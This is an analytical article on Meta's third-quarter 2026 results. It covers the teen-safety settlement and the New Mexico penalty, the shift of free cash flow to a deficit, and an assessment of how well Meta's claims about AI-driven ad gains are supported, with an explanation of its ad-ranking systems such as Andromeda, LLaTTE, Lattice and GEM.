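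The $9.89 billion charge is well below even the fixed payments. One likely reason is that a dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today. If Meta pays the $12.7 billion in ten equal installments, they are worth about $9.3 billion now at an interest rate of 6%. Adding the $575 million for privacy claims and the states' costs gives $9.9 billion, very close to the actual charge. But the 6% is an assumption, and Meta may also have set aside some of the money in earlier quarters. If the calculation is roughly right, the charge leaves out the conditional $5.3 billion, and Meta could have to book more later.

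The payments are small for a company of Meta's size. An annual installment of $1.27 billion is less than two days of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

Meta also agreed to measures to protect teenagers online, according to Telecompaper's *Meta expects USD 10 bln Q3 legal expense* (2026). If these measures reduce how much teenagers use the apps, Meta will have fewer chances to show them ads. This would appear in its accounts as slower growth in impressions rather than as a legal charge, and the third quarter is too early to show much of it because Meta only made the agreement in August. Teenagers who lose the habit of using Instagram may also use it less as adults, when they have more money to spend on advertisers' products. Outsiders cannot estimate this effect well from Meta's accounts.

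### The New Mexico penalty

New Mexico did not join the August agreement and has two cases of its own. The larger one began over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and later grew to include claims about content moderation. On 25 September 2026, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act more than 43 million times.

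Judge Francis J. Mathew set the penalty on 21 October. Rijo reported that the judge counted 43,899,720 violations at up to $5,000 each, a maximum of about $219.5 billion, and reduced this to $25 billion without stating a method. New Mexico's lawyers wanted $35 billion to $40 billion, while Meta argued for roughly $3.4 billion.

Even without the teen settlement charge, Meta's operating income for the quarter would have been smaller than the penalty. The penalty also carries interest of 15% a year, or about $3.75 billion, roughly three times the yearly installment in the August settlement. The judge didn't specify whether the interest is simple or compound. If Meta appealed for three years and then lost, it would owe about $36 billion with simple interest or $38 billion with compound interest.

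Meta intends to appeal and has warned that it may have to post a bond or other collateral during the appeal. One of its lawyers argued that the jury never found that anyone in New Mexico had seen the statements in question or been harmed by them. An appeals court could reduce the penalty a lot or leave it unchanged. The gap between $3.4 billion and $25 billion gives some idea of how uncertain the cost is. Judge Mathew hasn't decided whether to order changes to how Meta operates, according to Rijo's account of the October filing.

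The other New Mexico case is about the safety of young people. In March 2026, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. In August, the court added about $567 million and ordered changes to Meta's services in the state. Meta asked the court to cancel both judgments, and the court put the judgment on hold.

Meta set aside an undisclosed amount for the penalty but hasn't said whether it booked this in the third quarter or will book it in the fourth. The timing affects how much of the fall in margin came from legal costs. If Meta booked $3.4 billion in the third quarter, the amount it had proposed to the court, excluding both that and the teen settlement charge would bring the margin back to 41%. Legal costs would then explain the entire fall.

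The other figures make such a large amount unlikely. Excluding the special charges in both quarters, Meta's costs rose by about $3.3 billion between the second quarter and the third. The cost of revenue, which wouldn't include a legal penalty, accounts for $2.0 billion of this. All other costs rose by only $1.2 billion. If they included $3.4 billion for New Mexico, Meta's other spending must have dropped by more than $2 billion in three months. The job cuts saved some money, but probably not that much.

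Meta raised its forecast for total 2026 costs from $165–169 billion in July to $175–179 billion in October. The $10 billion increase is almost exactly the size of the teen settlement charge, which Telecompaper noted was not part of the July forecast. Meta has therefore either set aside a modest amount for the New Mexico case, offset a charge for it with savings elsewhere, or left it out of the forecast. If Meta set aside only a modest amount, losing the appeal could still reduce its profits in a later quarter by most of the $25 billion.

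### What the advertising business has to pay for

Meta's free cash flow fell from $10.63 billion to negative $2.12 billion because its capital expenditure, including lease payments, rose from $19.4 billion to $34.91 billion. Cash from operations rose to $32.79 billion. The teen settlement contributed little to the fall in free cash flow because Meta will pay the states over ten years.

Advertising has to pay for nearly all of this spending. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta spent $19.8 billion on equipment and leases and still had $12.4 billion of free cash flow. Free cash flow fell to $0.8 billion in the second quarter, and Meta had none in the third.

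Meta will probably find it harder to cover its capital spending in the fourth quarter. It now expects capital expenditure of $135–145 billion for the full year, Xinhua reported, and had spent about $86 billion of this by the end of September. That leaves $49–59 billion for the last three months. If operations generate as much cash as in the third quarter, free cash flow will be between negative $16 billion and negative $26 billion. Meta usually generates more cash in the holiday season than in the summer, but it would need at least 50% more than in the third quarter to cover the spending.

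Meta can afford these costs for a while. It had $90.3 billion of cash and securities at the end of June, and it borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter. It also plans a new class of nonvoting stock for January 2027, which Gerut connected to the cost of its AI work.

The spending will also be hard to reverse. Meta has $454.52 billion of commitments it can't cancel, equal to about seven quarters of advertising revenue at the current rate. It will pay this over several years, so the total doesn't mean it faces a crisis. But if advertisers cut their budgets in a recession, Meta would still owe most of the money.

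Meta's advertising business did very well, generating $32.79 billion of cash in three months. Free cash flow was negative because Meta chose to invest more than that. Whether that decision was wise depends on what the new data centers eventually earn.

### A one-off cost or a lasting one

Interpretations of the 20% margin differ widely. The headline of Patton (2026), *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*, expresses the optimistic one. On this view, Meta paid once to end lawsuits with nearly every state, so the business should be judged by its results without the charge, a 35% margin and 11% growth in operating income.

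The $9.89 billion legal charge accounts for three-quarters of the fall in margin. It relates to harm that the states alleged had built up over many years, and Meta won't book the same charge again next quarter.

Large legal costs in general are harder to regard as a one-off. Meta booked $2.40 billion of legal charges in the second quarter and $9.89 billion in the third, together almost 10% of its revenue for those six months. The New Mexico penalty could be larger than both combined. Florida and the US Virgin Islands still have their own cases, and Li warned in October of further legal risks, including trials about young users, according to The Straits Times. Meta had already cautioned a year earlier that youth-related trials in 2026 might lead to large losses, as Local 10 reported.

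Meta earns more from advertising when people spend longer in its apps, and the teen cases concern the apps' effects on some of those people. Its legal costs may therefore count as a cost of selling advertising, although they are too irregular to estimate for a normal year.

The pessimistic view rests more on ordinary costs, which grew 36% while revenue grew 26%. The increase came from salaries, data centers and depreciation, which continue after a lawsuit ends. Meta's forecasts suggest that the gap won't close soon. The company has already booked $127.1 billion of costs in 2026, so its full-year forecast implies fourth-quarter costs of $48–52 billion. With revenue of $73–76 billion, the midpoints imply operating income of about $24.6 billion and a margin of 33%, slightly below the third quarter's 35% excluding the legal charge.

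About half of this further decline would come from Reality Labs. According to 杨, Meta expects the segment to lose $18–19 billion in 2026, which implies a fourth-quarter loss of $5.2–6.2 billion. Meta expects the loss to shrink to about $15 billion in 2027. Family of Apps' implied fourth-quarter margin is about 41%, close to the 42% it would have had in the third, so the advertising segment's margin may be settling at a lower level instead of continuing to fall. Meta tends to beat its revenue forecasts, and each extra $1 billion of revenue would add roughly a percentage point to the company's margin if costs stayed the same.

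In July, Meta still expected its operating income for 2026 to be higher than for 2025. In the first nine months, it was $54.6 billion, down $3.9 billion from $58.5 billion in the same period of 2025. Without the teen settlement charge, it would have risen by $6.0 billion.

How worrying the ordinary costs are depends on what they pay for. If most of the new spending goes to future products such as personal agents, it is weak evidence about the advertising business, and Meta could cut it if those products failed. If Meta needs the spending to keep improving its ads, it is part of the cost of selling them, and advertising has become less profitable.

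Zuckerberg's comments in July partly support both views. He told analysts that a substantial amount of Meta's computing power goes to training models and the rest to other uses, including improving the core business, but he gave no figure for either. But he also said that AI investments were accelerating every major part of the core business. Meta can't fairly credit AI with the growth in advertising revenue and then attribute all of its cost to something else.

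Excluding only the teen settlement, Family of Apps had an operating margin of 42%, down from 49% a year earlier. This is the least favorable estimate for the advertising business because it counts all the segment's other costs, including all the AI research, against advertising.

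## What Meta said about AI, and the results it gave

Meta spends so much on AI that investors want to know what it has done for the advertising business. On the 21 October call, Zuckerberg and Li gave many figures on this. A few measure the effect of a change to Meta's systems, such as an increase in viewing time. Others measure use, such as the number of advertisers who tried a tool, which can grow quickly even when the tool has no effect on sales.

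The most reliable way to measure an effect is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users or advertisers to two versions of a system and compares the results. Suppose Meta gives a random half of its users a new system for choosing videos and leaves the other half with the old one. Both halves experience the same news, holidays and economy, so if the half with the new system watches 4% more, the new system is almost certainly the reason.

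These are Meta's main figures, including one on ad ranking that it gave in July and repeated a week after the October call:

| Measure | Result | Compared with | Randomized? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per Instagram user | up at least 10% | a year earlier | No |
| Time on Facebook Reels | up at least 10% | a year earlier | No |
| Instagram Reels time, from changes in Q3 | up over 4% | presumably the old system | Probably |
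| Facebook Reels time, from a new way of finding posts | up 1% | presumably the old system | Probably |
| Facebook conversions, from ad-ranking changes in Q2 | up 15.7% | an unspecified older system | Probably |
| Advertisers using AI creative tools | nearly 10 million | nothing | No |
| Advertisers following the AI business assistant | nearly 5% more conversions, 9% more spending | similar businesses | Apparently not |
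| Revenue from partnership ads | up over 97% | a year earlier | No |

In those three cases Meta credited a gain to particular changes in its systems. Internet companies normally measure such changes with A/B tests, so Meta probably did too, but this is a guess.

### Content recommendation and time spent

*Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that time spent per Instagram user reached a record in the third quarter. Li said it grew by 10% or more, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), an abridged, AI-assisted Chinese translation of the call. Time on Reels, Meta's short videos, also grew by at least 10% on Facebook, and time per user on Threads grew by more than 20%.

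Li credited more relevant, more personalized and newer recommendations. That is plausible, but a comparison with the previous year can't separate their effect from that of everything else that changed. For example, the football World Cup ran into July 2026, and fans presumably watched many clips of the matches.

Li gave a more useful figure for Instagram Reels: "our relevance launches in Q3 increased Reels time spent by over 4%." Part of the gain came from a new model that ranks a sequence of Reels together instead of scoring each one separately. This can help because the best next video depends on what came before it, and someone who likes cooking videos may not want five in a row.

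Total time on Instagram rose by less than 4%. If people spend half of their Instagram time on Reels (an invented figure), a 4% increase in Reels time adds 2% to total Instagram time, or less if some of those minutes came from the main feed. A change that Meta made in mid-September would have raised average Reels time for the quarter by only about 0.6%, because it was running for two of the thirteen weeks.

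If Meta raised time spent on Reels by 4% every quarter, however, it would rise 17% in a year. Assuming again, for illustration, that Reels makes up half of Instagram time, total time on Instagram would rise about 8.5%, which is most of the 10% increase that Li reported.

On Facebook, Meta finished introducing a new system for finding posts to recommend. It labels posts by their meaning and can pick out good ones before many people have reacted to them. The system now covers half of Reels traffic and about a quarter of the feed posts that don't come from friends, and it raised time spent on Reels by 1%. This change therefore explains at most a tenth of the year's growth in time spent on Facebook Reels.

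Almost 45% of the Reels that Instagram recommends are now less than a day old, up more than 11 percentage points from the second quarter. The figure doesn't measure whether people watch more as a result. Better models may not be the only cause of the increase, because Instagram also changed its algorithm in April to favor original creators.

More time in the apps gives Meta more chances to show ads. Li attributed the 7% rise in ads per person to higher engagement and changes to ad load, so content recommendation can account for at most that 7%, unless people would otherwise have spent less time in the apps than a year earlier. At last year's prices, a 7% rise is worth roughly $3.5 billion.

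### Ad ranking

Much as in July, Li attributed the 14% rise in the average price per ad to better ad performance and a stronger economy, partly offset by more impressions in places where ads are cheap. The translation gives no separate figure for ad performance, the part that better ad ranking would affect. Currency had almost no effect, since Li reported 26% growth in advertising revenue both with and without exchange-rate effects. Price growth in constant currency was therefore slightly over 14%, below the 15% that Meta's July forecast implied.

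Meta's most specific claim about ad ranking concerns the second quarter. *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes a 28 October announcement in which Meta said that improvements to the ranking system led to 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook.

Together these figures imply that conversions per click rose 6.8% (1.157 ÷ 1.083 = 1.068). People clicked on more ads and were also more likely to buy after clicking. This is a good sign, because a system can easily raise clicks by favoring sensational ads that don't lead to purchases.

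Either the quarter was unusual or, in reporting the 15.7% gain, Meta probably compared the new system with a much older one. If Meta improved conversions by 15.7% every three months, they would rise 79% in a year. Even with the price per ad up 14%, the cost per conversion would then fall by more than a third, and advertisers would almost certainly notice.

More conversions also don't necessarily bring Meta more revenue. If a shop spends a fixed $1,000 and gets 58 purchases instead of 50, Meta still earns $1,000. It earns more only if the shop raises its budget in response, or if other businesses see the better results and start bidding.

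### Adding gains from separate tests

Meta publishes many gains of this kind. A week before the results, *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Meta credited GEM, one of its ad-ranking models, with that gain and a 12% rise in the share of ads that people click. Adding or compounding the 18.9% and the 15.7% for Facebook would produce a total with little meaning.

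The main problem is that both figures probably include some of the same purchases, because GEM is one of the systems that Meta credited with the 15.7%.

Two different systems can also find the same buyers. Imagine a shop that gets 100 purchases from its ads. In one test, Meta adds system A and purchases rise to 110. In another test, it adds only system B and purchases again rise to 110. What happens with both systems depends on whom they find:

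| Extra buyers that A and B find | Purchases with both | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| The same ten people | 110 | 10% |
| Five in common | 115 | 15% |
| Twenty different people | 120 | 20% |

The two tests give the same results in every row, so Meta would have to test A and B together to learn the total. The total could even be more than 20% if A finds more suitable ads and B is good at choosing among them, because each would make the other more useful.

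Meta presumably keeps the changes that do well in tests and drops the rest. Some of the changes it keeps did well partly by chance, so their real effects are smaller than their test results. Adding up dozens of these results therefore overstates their combined effect.

Meta's gains also aren't all measured in the same unit. The 4% is a gain in minutes of Reels on Instagram, while the 15.7% is a gain in conversions on Facebook. An outsider would need to know how much revenue each one produced to combine them.

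### AI tools for making ads

Rijo reported that nearly 10 million advertisers used Meta's AI tools for making ads. One recent tool is Ads Creative Studio, which MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) covered in October. Advertisers can use it to produce several versions of a video with different lengths, captions or endings.

The ten million figure measures only use of the AI tools. An advertiser who accepts one AI-written caption may count the same as one who makes every ad with them. The figure also doesn't show whether the ads led to more sales.

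The tools could help advertisers a lot without helping Meta much. A bakery that no longer pays a designer $200 for an ad can keep the money, and Meta earns more only if the bakery spends it on more ads. Creative tools could also bring in businesses that couldn't afford to make an ad before. Those businesses would add to demand in the auction, but a count of users includes both them and existing advertisers.

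### The business assistant

Meta's AI business assistant recommends changes to an advertiser's campaigns. Advertisers that used its recommendations got nearly 5% more conversions at the same cost per conversion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026). They also increased their ad spending by 9% compared with similar businesses that didn't use them.

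This looks like some of the best evidence from the call, because it connects an AI product to both sales and spending. But the two figures don't fit together:

spending = conversions × cost per conversion

A shop that gets 100 conversions at $20 each spends $2,000. If it gets 5% more conversions at the same cost per conversion, it spends $2,100, or 5% more. If it instead spent $2,180, or 9% more, on those 105 conversions, each would cost $20.76, which is 3.8% more than $20.

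Both figures can still be correct if they cover different advertisers, campaigns or months, but EconoTimes doesn't say what each one covers. For example, Meta may have counted conversions only in the campaigns that the assistant changed, but counted spending across all of an advertiser's campaigns.

Averaging could also explain the gap. Suppose one advertiser keeps spending $100 while another raises its spending from $900 to $990, and both pay the same per conversion as before. Their conversions rise by 0% and 10%, an average of 5%, but their combined spending rises by 9%.

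A more serious problem is that advertisers choose whether to follow the recommendations. Imagine that the assistant has no effect at all and that there are two kinds of shops. Growing shops had already decided to spend 20% more this quarter, while steady shops had decided to spend the same as before. The owners of growing shops work on their ads more often, so they are more likely to try the assistant:

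| | Growing shops | Steady shops | Average rise in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shops that follow the recommendations | 650 | 350 | 13% |
| 1,000 shops that don't | 200 | 800 | 4% |

Spending rises nine points more among the shops that follow the recommendations, even though the recommendations have no effect. These shops would probably get more conversions too, simply because they bought more ads.

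Meta compared the users with similar businesses, which should remove some of this bias. It can match shops by traits like size, industry and past spending, but not by things it doesn't know, such as whether the owner has just rented a second warehouse. Meta might have seen no difference between the growing and steady shops in the table until this quarter.

Self-selection can also hide a benefit. If owners mostly ask for help when their ads are doing badly, a simple comparison with other businesses would make the assistant look less useful than it is.

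The extra spending may also result from the assistant's advice. If the assistant recommends a larger budget and the advertiser agrees, Meta earns more whether or not the extra ads increase the advertiser's sales. That gain may not last once the advertiser checks its sales.

The unchanged cost per conversion is impressive because an advertiser that spends more usually has to pay more for each additional purchase, as Meta has already shown its ads to the most likely buyers. If the assistant really helped shops get 5% more conversions without raising the cost of each, it was valuable to them.

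Meta could measure the effect of its recommendations with an A/B test. It could offer them to a random half of advertisers, then compare that whole half's spending, including that of advertisers who ignored the advice, with the other half's. If a third of the advertisers offered the recommendations followed them, and their half spent 3% more than the other, the recommendations would have raised spending by about 9% among those who followed them. Meta may have run a test like this, but EconoTimes describes the comparison group as businesses that "did not use" the recommendations, which suggests that it didn't.

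Even if the 9% effect is real, it could add little to Meta's total advertising revenue. If the advertisers who follow the recommendations account for a tenth of that revenue, the effect would add less than 1%.

*Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta announced an enhanced assistant in October and was testing better conversational guidance. The third quarter had already ended, so the results on the call presumably come from the older version of the assistant.

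### Partnership ads

Revenue from partnership ads, which let a business pay to promote a creator's post, rose more than 97%, the fastest growth Li reported for an advertising product. The $15 billion run rate for these ads measures use, as the number of advertisers does, but it does so in dollars.

The growth in partnership ads also isn't evidence about AI. A cosmetics company might buy a partnership ad because its customers trust a certain creator, and could have done so without Meta's new models. AI may have made the format more profitable, since ad ranking still decides who sees the post, but the growth rate doesn't show how much was due to the appeal of creators and how much to the quality of the ranking.

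Meta has tested partnership ads itself. *Meta says partnership ads cut incremental purchase costs 45% in EMEA tests* (Rijo, 2026) describes results from campaigns in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in which partnership ads made up 30% of the mix. An incremental purchase is one that wouldn't have happened without the ads. The result covers only these purchases, and in this respect it is better evidence than the figures for the business assistant.

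The tests used a confidence level of 92%, below the usual 95%. At that level, roughly one test in twelve would find a difference even if partnership ads made none. Rijo also cited data from the IPA, a British advertising trade body, that put the return on creator advertising at 151 in the long term and 99 in the short term. 100 is probably the average for all advertising, in which case creator ads are no better than average at producing quick sales. That would fit poorly with the 45%, unless Meta's format works much better than other creator advertising.

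### Muse

Meta launched Muse, its most visible AI product, in September but has not reported any revenue from it. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada have set it up, and about a quarter of them use it on a given day. Zuckerberg said shopping is the most common use, with an average order above $200.

Meta plans to charge merchants a commission on these purchases, but Rijo reported that it has not given a rate or a date. It also sells subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to *Meta大涨！Q3营收超预期，上调AI资本开支，拟发行无投票权新股* (杨, 2026). Most people use Muse for free. Even if all 10 million had paid $20 in September, Meta would have earned $200 million, or 0.3% of the quarter's revenue, so Muse can't explain the quarter's growth.

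For now, Muse mainly adds to Meta's costs. Zuckerberg said it needs a great deal of computing power, and that Meta expects to use that power at least ten times as efficiently within a year.

### What Meta said a year earlier

Meta made similar claims about the third quarter of 2025. *Meta Platforms Q3 2025* (The Acquirer's Multiple, 2025) reported that Lattice, a system that replaced about 100 separate ad models, had raised conversions by nearly 3%. According to StatementDog's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, advertisers who used Advantage+, Meta's automated campaign tools, to collect potential customers' contact details paid 14% less per contact.

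Meta also reported that people were spending more time on its apps. *Meta Platforms, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*, an AI-generated summary, lists year-over-year increases of 5% on Facebook and more than 30% for video on Instagram. It also lists a 10% increase on Threads from the previous quarter, which it attributes to better ranking. Reels had a run rate of $50 billion that year.

The gain in conversions went from nearly 3% to 15.7% in less than a year, but the 3% was for a single system and the 15.7% was for all the quarter's improvements to ad ranking on Facebook, so the increase doesn't show that Meta's AI is improving faster. Advertising revenue grew 26% in the third quarter of both 2025 and 2026, so larger gains in conversions didn't speed up growth, though they may have kept it from slowing as the business got bigger.

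The other figures are also hard to compare. Meta reported time spent on Instagram video in 2025, but time spent on Instagram as a whole in 2026. It gave a run rate for Reels in 2025 and for partnership ads in 2026. Meta may have good reasons for each choice, but a company that picks new measures every year can pick the ones that look best. Publishing the same measure every quarter, such as the average cost per conversion, would be much more informative.

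### How much growth came from AI

Meta credited AI with helping engagement and ad sales, but EconoTimes noted that the company didn't specify how much of the increase in revenue came from AI. To explain growth, the right comparison is with the systems Meta was using a year earlier. Compared with having no machine learning at all, AI accounts for most of the business, since Meta would otherwise have to show people ads almost at random and its revenue would probably collapse, but this was also true in 2025.

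Meta could estimate how much its newer systems added to advertising revenue by keeping a small random group of users on last year's systems. Its apps brought in $17.32 of advertising revenue per daily user in the third quarter, up $3.17 from a year earlier. If users on the old systems had brought in $15.70 (an invented figure), the newer systems would account for $1.62 of the increase, or about half.

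Even this would probably exaggerate the effect. Advertisers with fixed budgets would shift spending from users on the old systems to users on the new ones, whose ads work better. Part of the $1.62 would then be money moved from one group to the other, which Meta wouldn't gain by giving everyone the new systems.

Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta hadn't yet reached the limit of what computing power could do for its core business, and that it had begun testing whether Muse Wonder could improve the ad and recommendation systems on its own. But he said it was hard to quantify how much models like Muse Wonder would help that business.

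## How the ad-ranking models work, and Meta's published experiments

Meta's engineers have published far more detail about its ad systems than its executives gave on the October call. When someone opens Instagram, these systems have well under a second to choose an ad from tens of millions. That is too little time to run the most accurate models on every ad, so the systems work in stages. A fast system first picks out a few thousand ads that might suit the person, a step engineers call retrieval. Slower, more accurate models then predict how the person would respond to each one, and the auction combines these predictions with the advertisers' bids. Ads that retrieval misses don't enter the auction, regardless of how much their advertisers would have paid.

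### Retrieval

Andromeda, which Meta introduced in December 2024 (Meta, 2024), does the retrieval. *Efficient Retrieval Scaling with Hierarchical Indexing for Large Scale Recommendation* (Fu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Meta uses for this step. One part of the model turns what Meta knows about a person into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each ad. A third part processes information about how the person and the ad relate, and a final network combines everything into a score. The part for the person runs only once, however many ads there are, so Meta can make it large.

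Scoring tens of millions of ads would still take too long, so the researchers arranged the ads in a tree, with similar ads on the same branch. The system scores whole branches first, then searches only the best ones. In an invented example, a million ads are split into 100 groups, each containing 100 subgroups of 100 ads. The system scores the 100 groups and keeps the best five. It then scores the 500 subgroups in those five groups, keeps the best 20, and scores the 2,000 ads they contain. It computes 2,600 scores in total, instead of a million.

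A good ad may not reach the right people if it sits on a bad branch. If a camping shop's ad for children's raincoats ends up among the tents, parents who never camp won't see it. To reduce this problem, Fu and colleagues trained the tree together with the model, so that the branches depend on both what the ads contain and how people respond to them.

Meta reported that Andromeda raised recall, the share of the best ads that retrieval finds, by 6% and ad quality by 8% "on selected segments." Neither figure measures a gain in sales, and Meta didn't describe the test behind them. Meta also reported that advertisers who turned on AI targeting features for the first time had a 22% higher return on ad spending. Those advertisers chose to turn the features on, so this figure has the same weakness as the business assistant figure.

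Retrieval matters more as advertisers make more ads, because a shop with fifty versions of an ad benefits from them only if Meta can find the right one for each person. In 2024, over a million advertisers were already using Meta's generative tools to make more than 15 million ads a month.

### Ranking, and what a better prediction changes

For each ad that survives retrieval, a ranking model predicts the probability of each response, such as 3% for a click and 0.2% for a purchase. Engineers can't check one such prediction, because the person either buys or doesn't. They check billions of them together, using a measure called normalized entropy:

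normalized entropy = average error of the model ÷ average error from always predicting the overall rate

The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened. If someone buys, a model that predicted a 5% chance of a purchase has a smaller error than one that predicted 0.1%. A model that always predicts the overall rate scores 1, and lower scores are better.

Even a large improvement in prediction can lower normalized entropy only slightly. Suppose 2% of people click on an ad, and a new model identifies which half click 1% of the time and which half click 3% of the time. Advertisers would value this a lot, since the second group is three times as likely to click as the first. But normalized entropy falls only from 1 to 0.973, because whether a particular person clicks is still mostly chance. *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considered a fall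 of just 0.02% enough to affect Meta's revenue measurably.

A more accurate prediction can change which ad wins. Imagine a woman who bought a sofa last week and has since watched several videos about marathon training. Meta's old model uses only her age and city, while the new one also uses her recent activity. Three advertisers want to reach her, and each ad has a user value of 1 cent (all of these numbers are invented):

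| | Furniture store | Shoe shop | Watch maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid for a purchase | $50 | $20 | $30 |
| Old predicted chance of a purchase | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Old total value | 11 cents | 7 cents | 4 cents |
| New predicted chance of a purchase | 0.04% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| New total value | 3 cents | 17 cents | 13 cents |

With the old model she sees an ad for another sofa, and with the new one she sees an ad for running shoes. If the new predictions are right, she is 20 times as likely to buy the shoes as the sofa.

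If the winner again pays just enough to beat the runner-up, the shoe shop pays 12 cents for the impression. For a thousand people like her, it pays $120 and gets eight purchases. That is $15 per purchase, $5 less than it was willing to pay. The furniture store loses the auction but is also better off, because it had been paying 6 cents for a 0.04% chance of a $50 purchase, which is worth only 2 cents.

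Meta earns 12 cents instead of 6 only because the watch maker also wants to reach runners. Without the watch maker, the shoe shop would need to beat only the furniture store's new total value of 3 cents. It would pay Meta 2 cents, a third of what Meta earned with the worse model. Better predictions can therefore lower the price of an impression by leaving the winning ad with no close competitor.

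### Models that read a person's past actions

Older ranking models relied heavily on features that engineers designed by hand, such as how often a person had clicked on ads. A count like this leaves out the order of events. Someone who compares tents and then buys one probably doesn't need another, but someone who bought a tent years ago and is comparing tents today might.

LLaTTE, the system that Xiong and colleagues built, takes in a chronological list of a person's actions, with the time, type and item involved for each. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to identify which past actions matter for a prediction.

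The researchers tested which actions to include in a history of 1,000 actions. An even mix of ad views and conversions worked best. Normalized entropy was 0.15% worse with only views, which are weak evidence of what a person will buy. It was about 0.1% worse with only conversions, which are so rare that a list of 1,000 includes old purchases that may no longer be relevant. They also added descriptions of what each post or ad contained, partly from Meta's Llama language models. Without these descriptions, making the network deeper barely helped.

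Long histories take too long to process while someone waits for an ad. The live ranking model can handle only about 400 actions of each type. Meta therefore splits the work between two models:

1. A large model runs in the background after a person does something important, usually a conversion. It processes a long history and stores a summary of 2,048 numbers.
2. When the person opens the app, a small model looks up the summary and combines it with the person's latest actions and the ads on the shortlist.

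The large model uses more than 45 times as much computation on the history as the small one. Its input doesn't include which ads the person will be considered for, so its summary has to be general. Only about half of any improvement in the large model carried over to the live predictions.

In several large A/B tests, the two models together reduced normalized entropy by about 0.25% and raised conversions on Facebook's Feed and Reels by 4.3%, with no measurable delay. This is stronger evidence than most of what Meta tells investors, because the researchers identified the change they tested and randomized the comparison. However, they don't report the tests' size or length.

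Xiong and colleagues also estimated that the result was worth "hundreds of millions of dollars in annual revenue." Based on its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, Meta was selling about $200 billion of ads a year at the time. A gain of $200 million to $900 million is 0.1% to 0.5% of that. Facebook Feed and Reels are a large part of Meta's business, though not all of it, so revenue must have risen by a much smaller percentage than conversions did. This would be expected if many advertisers kept their budgets the same and got more conversions for their money.

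An improvement worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year adds at most about $225 million a quarter, less than 2% of the $12.98 billion by which quarterly ad revenue grew in the third quarter of 2026. Meta makes many such improvements, and some may be worth more, but it would need dozens of this size to explain most of its growth.

### What more computing buys

Meta researchers had already shown in 2024, with a ranking model called Wukong, that such models keep improving as they get larger. Xiong and colleagues measured the rate for sequence models. They found that the improvement in normalized entropy depends on the logarithm of the computing used:

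improvement = α × log₁₀(computing) + a constant

Each tenfold increase in computing therefore brings the same improvement, α, which was about 0.1% for the large background model. If half of that improvement reaches the live predictions, ten times as much computing improves them by about 0.05%. This might increase conversions by roughly 0.9%, based on the A/B tests, where an improvement of 0.25% came with 4.3% more conversions. Another 0.9% increase would take a hundred times the original amount of computing.

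Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026), an August post on the same approach, describes the curve as showing no signs of saturation. Costs can still rise steeply, because each gain requires far more computing than the last unless engineers find a more efficient design. Because they often have, the curve for any one design is a poor forecast of Meta's future spending.

In the same post, Meta credited sequence models and other changes with 6% more conversions on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook. The Facebook figure is lower than the earlier 4.3%, even though it includes more changes. It may cover parts of Facebook beyond Feed and Reels, or a different period.

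### Lattice: fewer, shared models

Meta used to train a separate ranking model for almost every combination of a place and a goal, such as clicks on ads in Reels. There were thousands of these combinations. *Meta Lattice* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with this approach. Meta couldn't afford to enlarge every model, so it improved only the most important ones. Each model also learned from its own data, so a model for a new type of ad had little to learn from. Meta has said it also changed its approach because the data it can now access for its ads is less detailed.

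Lattice groups related tasks and trains one model for each group. In one experiment, researchers merged two models that predicted clicks in different places. At first, predictions got 0.36% better in one place and 0.15% worse in the other. After the researchers changed the training to keep predictions consistent across the two places, both improved, by 0.46% and 0.13%. The merged model also used a third less computing than the two separate ones.

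Lattice also accounts for purchases made days after someone sees an ad. Advertisers set an attribution window, which is the period after an ad during which Meta credits a purchase to it. If someone sees an ad on Monday and buys on Friday, a model trained on Monday's results would treat the ad as a failure. Waiting a week would capture the purchase but leave the model a week out of date. Lattice randomly assigns each impression to a short or a long window and trains on both. For live ads, it uses only the predictions for the longest window.

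Luo and colleagues then compared Lattice with the separate models it replaced, using live traffic. They reported that Lattice produced up to 6% more conversions, 11.5% higher ad quality and a 10% gain in "revenue-driving top-line metrics," while using 20% less computing capacity. They attributed 36% of the top-line gain to choosing which tasks to merge, 23% to the new network design and the rest to other parts of the system.

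The researchers don't define these metrics, and the test covered only some of Meta's ad models, so the 10% figure doesn't mean that Meta's revenue rose by 10%. They also don't say whether they assigned people at random, how many people took part or how long the comparison lasted. The capacity saving may be the most interesting result for investors, because better AI made ads cheaper to run in this case.

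### GEM: a large model that teaches small ones

GEM (Generative Ads Recommendation Model) is much too large to score thousands of ads in a fraction of a second. According to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026), it has trillions of parameters in lookup tables, which hold numbers for things like individual users and ads, and billions more in the network itself. Meta trains it on several thousand of the latest chips. Over the past year, Meta quadrupled the computing used to train GEM and doubled how efficiently it used its chips, so the cost probably grew much less than fourfold.

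Meta uses GEM mainly to train hundreds of smaller models that choose the ads people see (Meta, 2025). The basic technique is knowledge distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from the predictions of a large one (the teacher) as well as from real outcomes.

Suppose two people see an ad for shoes and neither buys them. Meta's data has the same "no" for both. But GEM might have given one of them a 4% chance of buying and the other 0.1%. The small model can learn from these numbers that the two people are very different, which it would otherwise need many more impressions to discover. During training it tries to reduce the sum of two errors:

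training error = error against what happened + error against the large model's prediction

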